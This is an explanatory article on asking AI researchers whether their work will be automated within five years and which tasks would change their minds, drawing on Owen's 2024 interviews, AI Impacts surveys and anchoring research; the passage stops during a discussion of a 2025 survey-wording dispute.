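# Asking researchers whether their work will be automated within five years, and which tasks would change their minds

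## What the two questions are and why researchers are asked them

To estimate when machines will do work that people do now, some forecasters extend a trend in computing power or test scores, others rate occupations by how well they seem to suit machines, and others ask the people who do the work. Interviewers who use the last method can ask just two questions. They first ask a researcher whether AI will have automated a large fraction of the researcher's daily work by a set date, usually five years ahead. They then ask which tasks, if AI could do them, would change the answer. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, put a close variant of these questions to eight AI researchers, and AI researchers remain the usual respondents.

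### An invented interview

Suppose that in December 2026 an interviewer asks a researcher who studies how to choose training data for language models, "By December 2031, will AI be doing a large fraction of the work you do on a normal day now, without you?" She thinks it more likely than not and, when pressed for a number, says 60%. AI agents already write nearly all her code, so she spends her day choosing experiments, checking what the agents did and working out why a result came out strangely. She expects to keep choosing experiments for a long time.

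The interviewer then asks which tasks would change the researcher's estimate a lot if she saw AI do them. She would raise it to 90% if an agent could start from a surprising result, spend a week finding the cause, and be right so often that she stopped checking. An agent that wrote better papers would not change her estimate, because she spends only a few days a year on papers. If she is still rereading the agents' work line by line in two years, she will lower it to 30%.

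The week-long search for a cause is a view-changing task, or what some people call a needle-moving task, meaning one that would substantially change a researcher's forecast if AI could do it. Her remark about papers is also useful, because the interviewer learns from it that a striking advance in AI writing should not change this forecast.

### The basic terms

Asking researchers these two questions is a small example of expert elicitation, a planned procedure for getting judgements, often probabilities, from people who know a subject. Weather forecasters and engineers have long used it. So have the people who decide which medical treatments a health service should pay for, because they often have to decide before trial results are available. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of the evidence that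 companies sent to Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, in which 23 of 25 submissions drew on expert judgement.

Bojke and colleagues also compared 16 published guidelines for elicitation and found that they agree on little. Among other things, they agree that an interviewer should break a difficult quantity into smaller ones that the expert could observe directly, and that experts should give reasons for their judgements. Asking about tasks helps with both. The agreement reflects accumulated practice more than experiment, though, since Bojke and colleagues found almost no empirical evidence for most of the choices the guidelines cover. Bojke and colleagues also treat elicitation as a way of getting numbers. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* extends it to qualitative matters such as the assumptions behind a model, and asking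 which tasks would change researchers' minds requires that wider sense.

Most people who use the method use it in semi-structured interviews. *How to use and assess qualitative research methods* places these between questionnaires, which have set questions, and free conversation. The interviewer works from a guide that lists the topics and perhaps some sub-questions, asks open-ended questions, and may spend longer on one topic or skip another. In the invented case, a questionnaire would have recorded the 60% but probably missed the remark about papers, which came up only because she could talk freely.

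A task is a piece of work, such as finding the bug that made a training run crash. An occupation is a bundle of tasks under one job title. Owen reports that economists who study automation find it happens task by task, so some parts of an occupation can change a great deal while others stay the same. This is why researchers are asked about "a large fraction of daily work", a question they can answer by going through the tasks of an ordinary week. The question of whether AI will replace AI researchers covers all their tasks at once, as well as hiring and budgets.

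"Automate" is ambiguous. A task is fully automated when AI completes it without a person doing any part of it. In partial automation, AI makes a person faster or better at a task that the person still does. Owen lists deskilling as a further form, in which technology lowers the skill that a task requires. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) rates tasks from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works from start to finish with little or no human involvement. At 2, a person mostly drives and AI speeds up parts of the task. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Two researchers who both expect AI to be at level 4 on most of their tasks could give opposite answers to the five-year question if only one of them counts level 4 as "automated". The interviewer therefore has to say which meaning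 is intended.

The last two terms, anchor date and anchoring, are easy to confuse. An anchor date is the fixed future date that every respondent is asked about, here December 2031. Anchoring is a bias in which answers shift toward a number mentioned in a question. If the interviewer had remarked that many people say 80%, the researcher's 60% might well have come out as 70%. Interviewers deliberately set an anchor date to make answers comparable, but a date can also cause anchoring, for example when an interviewer mentions 2031 and then asks in which year something will happen. Bojke and colleagues found weak evidence in the literature that training respondents beforehand may reduce the bias.

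### Why ask people about their own work, and about a near date

Large surveys have asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do everything an AI researcher does. In one, run by the research project AI Impacts, individual predictions ranged from years to centuries, and Owen notes that different phrasings of the question produced different results. Without knowing the reasons behind these predictions, a reader cannot tell whether someone who expects ten years and someone who expects two hundred disagree about the technology, about what the job involves, or about what would count as doing it. Owen interviewed researchers partly to find out why they disagree, and partly to collect claims that later work could test.

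Another approach rates occupations instead of asking workers. Most of this research uses O*NET, a US government database that describes about 1,000 jobs and the tasks in each, according to a review of 19 major studies of AI's effect on work (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026, *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*). Because the descriptions have to fit a whole economy, they are far too coarse for AI research. Epoch AI points out that the nearest entry to a researcher at a leading AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task listed there is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which would cover nearly everything an AI engineer does. Owen also estimates that such ratings, like a related method that matches tasks to patents, explain only perhaps 1 to 10% of past changes in hiring and wages.

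Test scores have a different weakness. A benchmark, a standard set of problems for scoring AI systems, has to be quick to run and easy to mark, so its makers favour tidy problems with clear answers. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) gives the example of GDPval, an expensive OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from many professions. Models matched industry experts on it soon after its release, but the visible effects on the economy stayed small. Its author then tried something closer to the interview method on himself. He took three tasks from his own work, spent 30 to 60 minutes getting AI agents to attempt each one, and wrote down when he expected them to succeed. He gave them even odds of rebuilding an interactive website for a complex economic model by late 2027, and of writing a publishable article from data he supplied by late 2028 or early 2029, although he finds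 the article much easier. A rating of his occupation as a whole would not have shown that difference.

Researchers know things about their work that nobody has written down, such as which steps take up the week, which ones only look routine, and how much checking an AI's output needs before anyone can rely on it. In their guidance for health care, Bojke and colleagues likewise advise choosing experts for their knowledge of the subject and then teaching them to express uncertainty, rather than looking for people trained in statistics. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, includes researchers' impressions among the indicators worth collecting, because staff at AI companies have "front-row seats", but notes that such impressions sometimes mislead.

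One objection to asking researchers is that a forecast requires knowing both what the work consists of and how fast AI will improve, and doing a job well teaches only the first. A chemist may know exactly which parts of an experiment are hard and have no idea what AI systems will be like in 2031. Asking about the next five years helps somewhat, because a respondent can start from the tools she uses now and where they fail, whereas for a question about 2075 she would have little to go on except her general attitude to technology. The near date gives respondents some basis for answering, though it doesn't show that they forecast well. It also lets people check the answer while it still matters.

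### Why AI research is the usual subject

Interviewers could ask researchers in any field the two questions, but they mostly ask people in AI research and development, the scientific and engineering work that improves AI systems. One reason is that these respondents know the tasks and also follow the technology closely, which a chemist or a historian might not. The larger reason is that AI that can do AI research can help to build its successor, which may be even better at AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which better systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better systems. If the loop ran strongly enough, it could compress years of progress into months or less, which they call an intelligence explosion.

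How much automation would speed up research depends on how quickly research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Chan and colleagues describe this with *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the work, progress fades over time if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if *r* equals 1, and accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* held at those levels and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. They call the uncertainty substantial, and the calculation begins from full automation. Before that point, a few hard-to-automate tasks or a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold back progress. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has empirical data on which tasks are likely to remain hard to automate or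 how tightly they would constrain progress. Researchers' answers about their own tasks are a reasonable place to start, though they cannot settle those questions.

The AI company Anthropic reports, according to Chan and colleagues, that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI did by itself, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The 26% figure seems to describe roughly level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, which is short of full automation, but the increase is large for five months. Toner and colleagues are concerned that, as automation increases, people would understand and control less of the research process and have less time to react to its results. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*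 (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that 20 of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

### What each answer is good for

The question about the date yields a forecast. Because every respondent considers the same date, an interviewer can compare one person's 60% with another's 20%, compare engineers with managers, or ask again a year later to see whether the forecasts have changed. These comparisons are valid only if respondents understood "a large fraction" and "automated" in the same way.

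The number doesn't show why the respondent chose it. Suppose two researchers both say 40%. One doubts that AI will become reliable enough to run experiments unsupervised. The other thinks it is nearly reliable enough, but expects her company to spend its computing power on training models instead of running agents. A run of flawless unsupervised experiments would raise the first researcher's forecast but barely change the second's, which depends on her company's computing budget. Asking which tasks would change their answers reveals the first researcher's reason immediately. It also reveals the second's if the interviewer follows up when she says that no task would make much difference.

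The answers also give people outside the interview something to watch for. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, participants who expected fast progress and participants who expected slow progress kept talking past each other because they held different unstated pictures of how automation works. Either side could explain away evidence against its view. When AI models fumbled with a mouse and keyboard, one side could see a deep limit and the other a defect in the software around the model. When AI took over more tasks, one side could see acceleration, while the other could reply that those tasks had been unusually easy to specify and check. A researcher who says in advance which task would change her mind has less room to reinterpret the evidence this way. She could still say later that the AI managed only an easy version of the task, so it helps if the interviewer gets her to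 describe the task exactly.

A list of tasks that would change researchers' minds leaves out some of what AI would need to do to automate their jobs. Epoch AI warns that people who reduce a job to one task, and then forecast when AI will do that task, tend to predict dates that are too early, because another part of the job then becomes the hard part. Its example is preparing for podcast interviews. If AI learns to write better questions in advance than the staff can, the hard part becomes asking a good follow-up while the guest is talking.

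## A worked case: eight AI researchers interviewed in 2024

The closest published example of such an interview is David Owen's study for the research group Epoch AI, published on 27 August 2024. The UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, funded it to gather evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research. By then, several groups were writing tests of whether an AI system could do parts of that research, and had mostly chosen the parts by intuition. Owen wanted to compare those choices with the work researchers do day to day, and to get researchers' opinions of two of the tests.

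### The participants and the interview

Owen invited researchers and engineers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, or had comparable experience. He looked for people who had invented better architectures or algorithms, improved models after their main training, or helped build large models, and he found them through recent papers, existing contacts and referrals. Of the eight participants, four had helped develop leading open-source models or language models at leading companies. Three of these focused on training models and one on evaluating finished models. The other four worked on post-training improvements, architectures and algorithms, or interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs.

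Three participants worked at large industry labs or had recently left one. Two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one had joined a start-up after a PhD. Their work affected what they reported. For two of them, running experiments was a serious job in itself, and one (participant 4 in Owen's numbering) kept a large spreadsheet to plan when each training job would run. People who worked on small experiments barely mentioned the effort of running them.

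Each interview lasted an hour. Owen set aside 5 minutes for introductions and terminology, 10 to 20 for the participant to describe a typical day, and 10 to 20 for predictions about automation. He allotted 20 to 40 minutes to the two tests, twice as long as for the predictions, and 5 to 20 to a general discussion of how to test AI on research tasks. The minimums add up to 50 minutes and the maximums to 105, so a long discussion of one part left less time for the others.

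To get a forecast, Owen asked each participant whether some of their tasks were "particularly amenable or not to AI automation in the next five years". He then asked why, what the automation would look like and what effects it would have. For each test he asked "How much of your time could be saved" if AI could automate tasks like it, and what examples came to mind. He also asked whether a system that solved the test could do the real task, and what was wrong with the test.

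Owen did not ask whether AI would do "a large fraction" of anyone's daily work, so anyone who cites his participants as having said yes or no to that question is interpreting their answers. His listed questions did not ask for a probability either. The percentages in his results come mostly from the discussion of the tests, and partly from his comparing a participant's forecast with that person's description of a working week. The phrase "a large fraction" is also absent from the nearest comparable questions. A year later, Field and colleagues asked about milestones that might indicate a rapid acceleration, but their published questions set no five-year date. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) has a five-year question, but it concerns human tasks in general: the median respondent thought it feasible to automate 21.5% of them at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. *The Future of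 Employment Revisited* (2021) reports a yes-or-no question about whether technology would take over a profession's characteristic tasks "to a significant degree within the next 10 years".

Owen also does not say when he held the interviews, so the exact end of "the next five years" is unclear, but it is no later than August 2029.

### What the participants expected

Participants described their work as a loop in which they form a hypothesis, design an experiment, run it, analyse the result and start again. They also read other people's work and talk to colleagues. One loop can start inside another, as when a researcher writing a prototype gets a strange number and has to form and test a hypothesis about it before continuing. This makes it hard to say how many hours any one task takes, and Owen does not estimate the time spent on planning. Six participants stressed that planning and choosing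 hypotheses are very important, but their descriptions suggested that these take little dedicated time. All eight said that engineering and debugging take a lot of time. AI that did only the engineering could therefore free much of a researcher's week but leave them the decisions on which the project depends.

Owen sorted the forecasts into three outlooks. Two participants, whom he called extremely optimistic, expected that within five years a researcher would describe an experiment in ordinary language and an AI agent would write the code and run it. Based on how the two described their time, Owen estimated that this could automate half or more of their work. Part of this has already happened. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI's share of Anthropic's approved code had passed 90% by November 2026.

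Four participants were somewhat optimistic. They expected better versions of the coding assistants they already had, and tools that inspect code for common mistakes, but little full automation. The last two were pessimistic and thought AI would keep helping with easier software engineering but do little for research. One of them, participant 1, put the gain from AI assistance at no more than 20 to 50%, and considered even that optimistic.

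Most participants said they had little confidence in these forecasts and were describing the most likely outcome. Because Owen did not ask for probabilities, participants who shared one of the three outlooks may have disagreed widely about the odds. A researcher who gave full automation a 40% chance and better assistants a 60% chance would sound the same as one who thought full automation impossible.

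The researchers disagreed much less about the order in which tasks would be automated. All eight expected automation over the five years to centre on coding, debugging and similar work, rather than on creating hypotheses or analysing results. Based on their comments, Owen rated writing prototypes, debugging and monitoring training runs as easier to automate, and high-level planning and analysing results as harder. He placed detailed planning, making existing code more efficient and organising large training jobs in between. Participants disagreed, for instance, about how formulaic detailed planning is. Senior researchers already hand some of it to juniors, so they might be able to hand it to a machine.

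When Owen asked what made automation hard, participants named five weaknesses of the AI systems they knew.

| Obstacle | A participant's example | Raised by | Of these, expected substantial improvement within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | An agent reports that a new method failed, and the researcher cannot tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake | 4 | 2 |
| Open-ended planning | Raise a model's score from 75% to 80% by whatever means work | 4 | 2 |
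| Long-context reasoning | A model can take in a whole code repository but cannot make proper use of it | 3 | 1 |
| Deep reasoning | Find an abstraction that suits both the researcher's purposes and the design of the chip | 2 | 0 |
| Novelty | Invent training methods that fail on small models and work only on very large ones | 2 | 0 |

All four participants who raised reliability pointed out that somebody has to check an unreliable system's work, and that this can use up the time saved. Participant 2 had already found this with AI-written code, and added that a human engineer can explain a piece of code better than the AI can. So unreliability reduces the value of an assistant as well as that of an agent working alone.

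Novelty included new ideas, but also things the researchers knew that were missing from the AI's training data because nobody publishes them. Participant 5 spent a lot of time on faults in large computing clusters, which research papers rarely describe. Participant 1 had to work out undocumented details of a chip's design to write fast code for it.

Two further objections would apply even to a capable AI. Two participants said that researchers need to know their own code in detail to interpret its results. Participant 8 argued that writing the code for something new yourself shows you every decision it involves, and that you need to remember those decisions when something later goes wrong. Three participants said that if agents needed a lot of computing power, a lab might prefer to use it for experiments and bigger models.

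### The two test tasks

Owen then showed participants two tests that were still under development. He had picked tasks that were too hard for the AI systems of the time but much easier than solving an open research problem. The tasks also resembled real research more than the usual competition puzzles did.

The sparse-attention test represents a common kind of work, running an experiment that somebody has already specified and reporting the results. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its attention step works out how much each token should draw on each of the others. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text of 10,000 tokens needs about 100 million. Sparse attention makes only some of these comparisons. If each token is compared with only 100 others, the total drops to about a million, but the model may miss connections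 between distant passages. In the test, the AI receives a model's code and its pretrained weights, the numbers learned in training. It must replace the ordinary attention with a sparse version, train the model a little more so that it adapts, and measure the model's performance.

The debugging test involves CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics chips. A CUDA stream is a queue of operations that the chip carries out in order. Several streams can run at once, which saves time, but the programmer has to make one stream wait whenever it needs a result that another has not finished computing. If the programmer forgets, the program may read incomplete data, depending on timing, so the same code may work on one run and fail on the next. The AI has to find and fix an error of this type in a machine-learning codebase.

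Five of the eight participants expected that an agent able to implement and run well-defined experiments would significantly accelerate AI research. Six expected as much from an agent that could debug. A few gave estimates of the time involved, which are easy to quote out of context:

- Participant 4 said that an agent of the first kind would automate "60% of my time". This participant had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, so the test matched the job unusually well.
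- Participant 3 put debugging at about 70%, but of the time spent coding, and only if everything after the code first fails counts as debugging. For someone who codes for half the week, that would be 35% of working hours.
- Participant 8 thought that an agent able to implement such experiments would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Two days out of four months is between 2 and 3%.

Participants were otherwise reluctant to say how much time debugging takes, so Owen's summary that agents able to pass such tests might automate half of researchers' current hours is based on a few people's descriptions of their own jobs. One participant also warned that counting hours could overstate or understate the effect of automating a task, because that effect varies so much between research projects.

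Much of the disagreement was about how closely each test resembled the harder versions of the task. Six participants stressed that some bugs are far worse than others. Participant 8 said the worst ones let the program run without an error message but make the results mathematically wrong, and that an agent that found those would be far more useful. Participant 5 said an agent would still be worth having if it fixed only the simpler errors and suggested what to try on the rest. Participant 7 noticed that a "well-defined" experiment could mean one with close examples in the AI's training data, or one for which the AI gets the same documents a human colleague would get. An agent that could run only the first kind would be much less useful, since training data rarely contains examples of new research.

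### Why the pessimists were pessimistic

The two participants who were pessimistic about the next five years also thought that solving the two tests would do little to speed up research. Owen's quotations indicate that they were participants 1 and 8. He calls the overlap intriguing because their pessimism is compatible with expecting much the same AI progress as other participants did. They may have disagreed with the others about how much a capability would speed up research rather than when it would arrive.

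Suppose two hypothetical researchers both give a 50% chance that by 2029 an agent will be able to implement any experiment they can specify. One thinks this would free 60% of her week, and the other thinks it would free 5%. When an interviewer asks about the next five years, the first sounds like an optimist about AI and the second like a sceptic, although they agree about the technology. Observing how much time researchers actually save with such an agent could help resolve their disagreement, but higher test scores would not.

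Owen's evidence is consistent with this reading but does not establish it. His list of questions has none about when AI would be able to pass the tests, so he had no direct way to separate the two kinds of disagreement. Participant 1 also doubted the technology itself, saying that predicting the next token was "a far cry" from the reasoning that research requires. In a shorter account published the same day, Owen counts six of the eight as sceptical that AI would soon be able to do such tasks, apparently everyone except the two extreme optimists. He also attributes most of the differences between forecasts to disagreement about when AI would automate engineering.

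The two accounts are compatible, as comparing the groups in pairs shows. The extreme optimists and the middle four agreed that an agent able to pass at least one of the tests would be valuable, but disagreed about whether it would come soon. Participant 4, in the middle group, expected mainly better coding assistance but also said that an agent could take over 60% of the job. The middle four and the pessimists both doubted that such agents would arrive soon, but disagreed about how much they would help. Owen's inference therefore explains the gap between the pessimists and the middle group much better than the gap between the pessimists and the extreme optimists. With only eight people, either pattern could be due to chance in who took part.

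Five participants suggested that a better test would measure how much more productive researchers become when they use AI tools, and the two pessimists were the most emphatic. The two extreme optimists wanted tests of agents working alone. Participant 1, though a sceptic, thought such agents could prove decisive, reasoning that an assistant can raise output only so far while a person still does the work, whereas AI that replaces the person's labour has no such limit.

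Owen also asked which other tasks a set of tests should include. Some suggestions were tedious, time-consuming jobs, such as monitoring a training run, reproducing an intermittent error, or adjusting the mix of training data. Others were difficult jobs that might hold up research after AI had taken over the easy ones. Participant 6 proposed giving an agent a system with no faults and asking it to improve performance. Participant 7 proposed having an agent predict a large model's behavior from small experiments. Nobody asked the participants how their five-year forecasts would change if AI did these things, so the suggestions are only candidates for tasks that would change their minds.

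Several participants wanted changes to the two tests. Four asked for many variations on each task, partly because a single test might resemble something in the AI's training data. Two wanted the tests to measure reliability better, for example by grading an agent's average attempt as well as its best. Participant 5 suggested splitting the sparse-attention test into perhaps 15 steps, so that it would show progress before any AI could complete all of it.

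### Limits and later use

Owen says a key limitation is that the work is qualitative. Participants estimated percentages of their time on the spot, and he calls these figures approximate and speculative. He suggests recording researchers' screens, or something similar, to measure how they spend their time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) similarly proposes that AI companies use software to track how their researchers divide their time. As of March 2026, the software still had to be built and deployed, and the privacy problems still had to be addressed.

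Even exact time estimates would cover only tasks, and Owen says it is unclear how automating tasks would translate into faster progress on a whole project. Computing power might run short, or the work that AI speeds up might become less valuable as more of it gets done. In March 2024, interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that everyone at their company had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That would multiply the thinking available by 900. The researchers guessed that AI progress would become 2 to 20 times faster, and most named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint. Their guesses were very uncertain too, but the gap between 900 and 20 suggests that a figure for labour saved could greatly overstate the gain in progress.

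A forecaster has since cited Owen's study as "some evidence" that novelty and open-ended planning matter a great deal for speeding up AI research. The forecaster was taking part in a pilot survey by METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, about how AI might accelerate its own development. The same participant doubted that a high score on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, would reveal much, because the tasks seemed to require little of either ability. Four of Owen's eight participants had raised open-ended planning as an obstacle, and two had raised novelty.

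## Choosing the date and asking for a probability

Owen's participants talked about "the next five years" and mostly gave no probabilities, so nobody can check afterwards how well they forecast. An interviewer who wants forecasts that can be scored has to name a calendar date and ask for a probability. The way the question is asked can also change the answer a lot. In one large survey, changing it doubled the time AI researchers expected it to take for machines to be able to do everything people do.

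### Why five years

Besides being near enough to picture and to check, the date should be far enough away that the answer is in doubt.

Three months is usually too short a period to ask about. Suppose a researcher gives a 20% chance that AI will be doing a large fraction of her work within five years. If the yearly chance stays constant, her chance for the next three months is about 1%. If the yearly chance starts near zero and rises steadily, her three-month chance is about 0.06%. People have little feel for the difference between such small numbers, and an interviewer would need hundreds of forecasts to tell which was closer. A three-month question mainly suits a company that has to decide now whether a model is safe to release.

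Forecasters often choose a date about a year away when they want their predictions scored soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses one such survey, run by the website AI Digest. One-year questions work well for quantities that change measurably in a year, such as test scores. But the share of a chemist's work that AI does may barely change in that time, so most chemists would give the same answer to a one-year question.

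Over ten years, nearly everything can change, including the respondent's job. A researcher asked in 2016 about 2026 would have had to imagine tools unlike any she had used, and whoever asked her would only now be finding out whether she was right. Leaving out the date is worse, because no event could ever show that the answer to "Will AI eventually do most of your work?" is no, and one respondent may be thinking of 2030 while another is thinking of 2100.

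Five years is a compromise between these, and the argument for it applies almost as well to four or six. That argument has become weaker for AI research, where a lot can now happen in months. Chan and colleagues note that the best AI systems could complete only seconds-long research tasks in 2023 and now complete some that take experts hours or days. They cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather depend on AI researchers alone than on the best human team working without AI. One of them had previously given even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

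A respondent who expects their work to be automated before 2030 will give a probability of about 97% for December 2031, and so will a colleague who expects it in 2030. To distinguish between them, the interviewer also needs to ask about an earlier date.

However far away the date is, the interviewer should name a specific day, such as 31 December 2031, because "in five years" refers to a different date in a January interview than in a June one. Repeated surveys have the same problem. AI Impacts asks about a fixed number of years from the survey, so each new survey is about different calendar years and its raw answers can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

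### Asking for a probability or for a year

An interviewer can ask a fixed-years question, which sets the date and asks for the probability, such as "How likely is it that AI will be doing a large fraction of your work by December 2031?" Or she can ask a fixed-probabilities question, which sets the probability and asks for the date, such as "By what year will there be a 50% chance that AI is doing a large fraction of your work?" In principle, both measure the same belief. Someone who answers "2036" to the second question should answer "50%" when asked how likely it is by 2036.

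The best evidence that people do not answer this way comes from AI Impacts, which surveyed authors from leading machine-learning conferences in 2016 (352 replies) and 2022 (738 replies). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports its 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in the previous year at six leading venues. A randomly chosen half of the respondents got fixed-years questions and the other half got fixed-probabilities questions. Each person kept the same form throughout to limit confusion. Because the split was random, a large difference between the halves must come from the wording and not from the kind of people in each.

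One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to judge when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median raw answers:

| Fixed probability | Median answer | Fixed number of years | Median answer |
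|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years | 10% |
| 50% | 20 years | 20 years | 30% |
| 90% | 50 years | 40 years | 50% |

Respondents who named years put a 10% chance at 5 years and a 50% chance at 20, while those who named probabilities put them at 10 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues found the same twofold gap after fitting a curve to each person's answers, with even odds after 17 years for the first group and 34 for the second. A journalist could use this survey to report either that AI researchers expect such machines in 20 years or that they think such machines are unlikely by then.

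The effect also appears in questions about a single occupation. Respondents asked for the probability that retail sales work would be automated by 2043 gave a median of 50%. When others were asked for the year when that probability would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that fixed-years questions also produced later forecasts in 2016, both from AI experts and from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. It calls the evidence modest and says AI Impacts had not seen the bias outside its own work. The 2022 and 2023 surveys repeated the result, but with nearly the same questions.

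Careless drafting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, its staff had people take the survey while saying aloud what they thought each question meant, then revised the questions accordingly.

Nobody knows which form of the question is more accurate, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, and they combine the two with equal weight. This is reasonable, but it makes their headline date of 2047 an average of two quite different sets of answers. Combining them also requires fitting a curve to each respondent's answers, because half gave years and half gave probabilities. Respondents never saw these curves, some of which fit badly. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the chance on the fitted curve was 99.98%. Adamczewski found that better-fitting curves hardly change the combined result, but recommends looking at the raw answers where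 possible. An interviewer who asks everyone about the same date can use the raw answers without fitting a curve.

AI Impacts published a fourth survey in September 2026, using answers it had collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580. The combined date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2047 to 2042, while the date for automating all occupations stayed at 2098. Portfolio does not separate the two question forms, so its figures do not show whether answers to them still differ by a factor of two.

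The 21 months between asking and publishing would be a serious problem for a five-year question, because more than a third of the five years would have passed before anyone read the forecasts.

### Anchors and lists of options

Psychologists had demonstrated anchoring long before these surveys. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Participants watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

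This experiment is good evidence against mentioning 2031 and then asking in which year something will happen. It is much weaker evidence against a fixed-years question. The wheel's number and the participants' answers were both percentages, so participants could start from the wheel's number and adjust it too little, whereas a fixed-years question gives a year and asks for a probability. The date might still affect the respondent if she takes it as a hint that the interviewer considers 2031 a likely time.

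Tversky and Kahneman also ran a test that is much closer to the choice between the two forms. For quantities such as the air distance from New Delhi to Beijing, one group named values that they thought had a 10% or 90% chance of being above the truth. A second group saw the first group's median values and gave the odds for each. Without any bias, the second group should have answered 9 to 1, but its median odds were 3 to 1. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to people starting from even odds, or from the value in the question, and adjusting too little when they judge a probability.

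In this test, the people who named values were too confident, since events they treated as 10% likely turned out true 24% of the time. The people who named probabilities were too cautious, since events to which they gave 34% on average turned out true 26% of the time.

A pull toward even odds explains only part of the AI Impacts results, because it should raise low probabilities as well as lower high ones. In the 2023 survey, the respondents who named probabilities gave a median of only 10% for ten years ahead, while the other half put a 10% chance at five years. Something else made the first group expect later dates, even where a pull toward 50% would have made them expect earlier ones.

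The way a question divides up the possibilities also affects the probabilities people give. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed this in five studies, reported in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). People seemed to start by giving every listed option the same probability and then adjust too little. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

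If an interviewer offers two options, "by the end of 2031" and "later", a researcher who splits the probability equally between them will give automation by the end of 2031 a 50% chance. If the interviewer instead lists 2027, 2028, 2029, 2030, 2031 and "later", an equal split will give it 83%. Researchers who know their own work well won't split the probability equally, but the longer list will probably still raise their answers. Asking about a single date avoids this.

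The dates in the AI Impacts survey, 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, divide the future into four periods, so respondents who gave each period an equal share of the probability would have answered 25%, 50% and 75%. The medians were lower at every date. Respondents evidently did not just split the probability evenly, although the list of dates could have moved them some way in that direction. An interviewer could test for this effect by asking one random group about 2031 alone and another about 2028, 2031 and 2036, then comparing the answers for 2031.

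### An early five-year question that nobody can score

The median respondent in *Forecasting Transformative AI* thought that AI would be able to do 40% of human tasks in five years. Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee ran this survey at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018, and 164 people completed it.

The five years ended in 2023, and we still can't tell whether 40% was right. The survey defined human tasks as "all unique tasks that humans are currently paid to do". Nobody has a list of these, or a rule for deciding when two similar tasks count as one. A task that a handful of people do once a year would count as much as driving a lorry. The question was also about what AI could feasibly do, so counting the tasks AI does in workplaces would not settle it. Respondents had to guess even the figure for 2018, which was not a forecast.

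They also gave only a best guess for each date. Even if the true figure for 2023 were known to be 30%, only a probability would show whether a respondent who had said 40% had considered 30% quite likely or almost impossible. Elsewhere in the survey, respondents did give probabilities for a few near-term events, such as whether OpenAI's software would beat a professional human team at the video game Dota 2, and anyone can check those against what happened.

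The survey also asked in how many years there would be a 50% chance that AI could do half of all human tasks, and the median answer was ten. Interpolating linearly between the fixed-years answers, 40% of tasks at five years and a median of 60% at ten, gives half of all tasks at about seven and a half years. The fixed-years question therefore produced the earlier forecast, the reverse of what AI Impacts found. The comparison is loose because the fixed-years answers are shares of tasks, while the ten-year answer is tied to a probability. Still, it is a reason not to adjust fixed-years answers on the assumption that they are always too late.

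### The dispute over three scenarios for 2030

Even a carefully run survey can have wording problems, as a dispute in late 2025 showed. The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly asks a panel of experts about AI. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked the panel which would best match events, without offering a fourth option.

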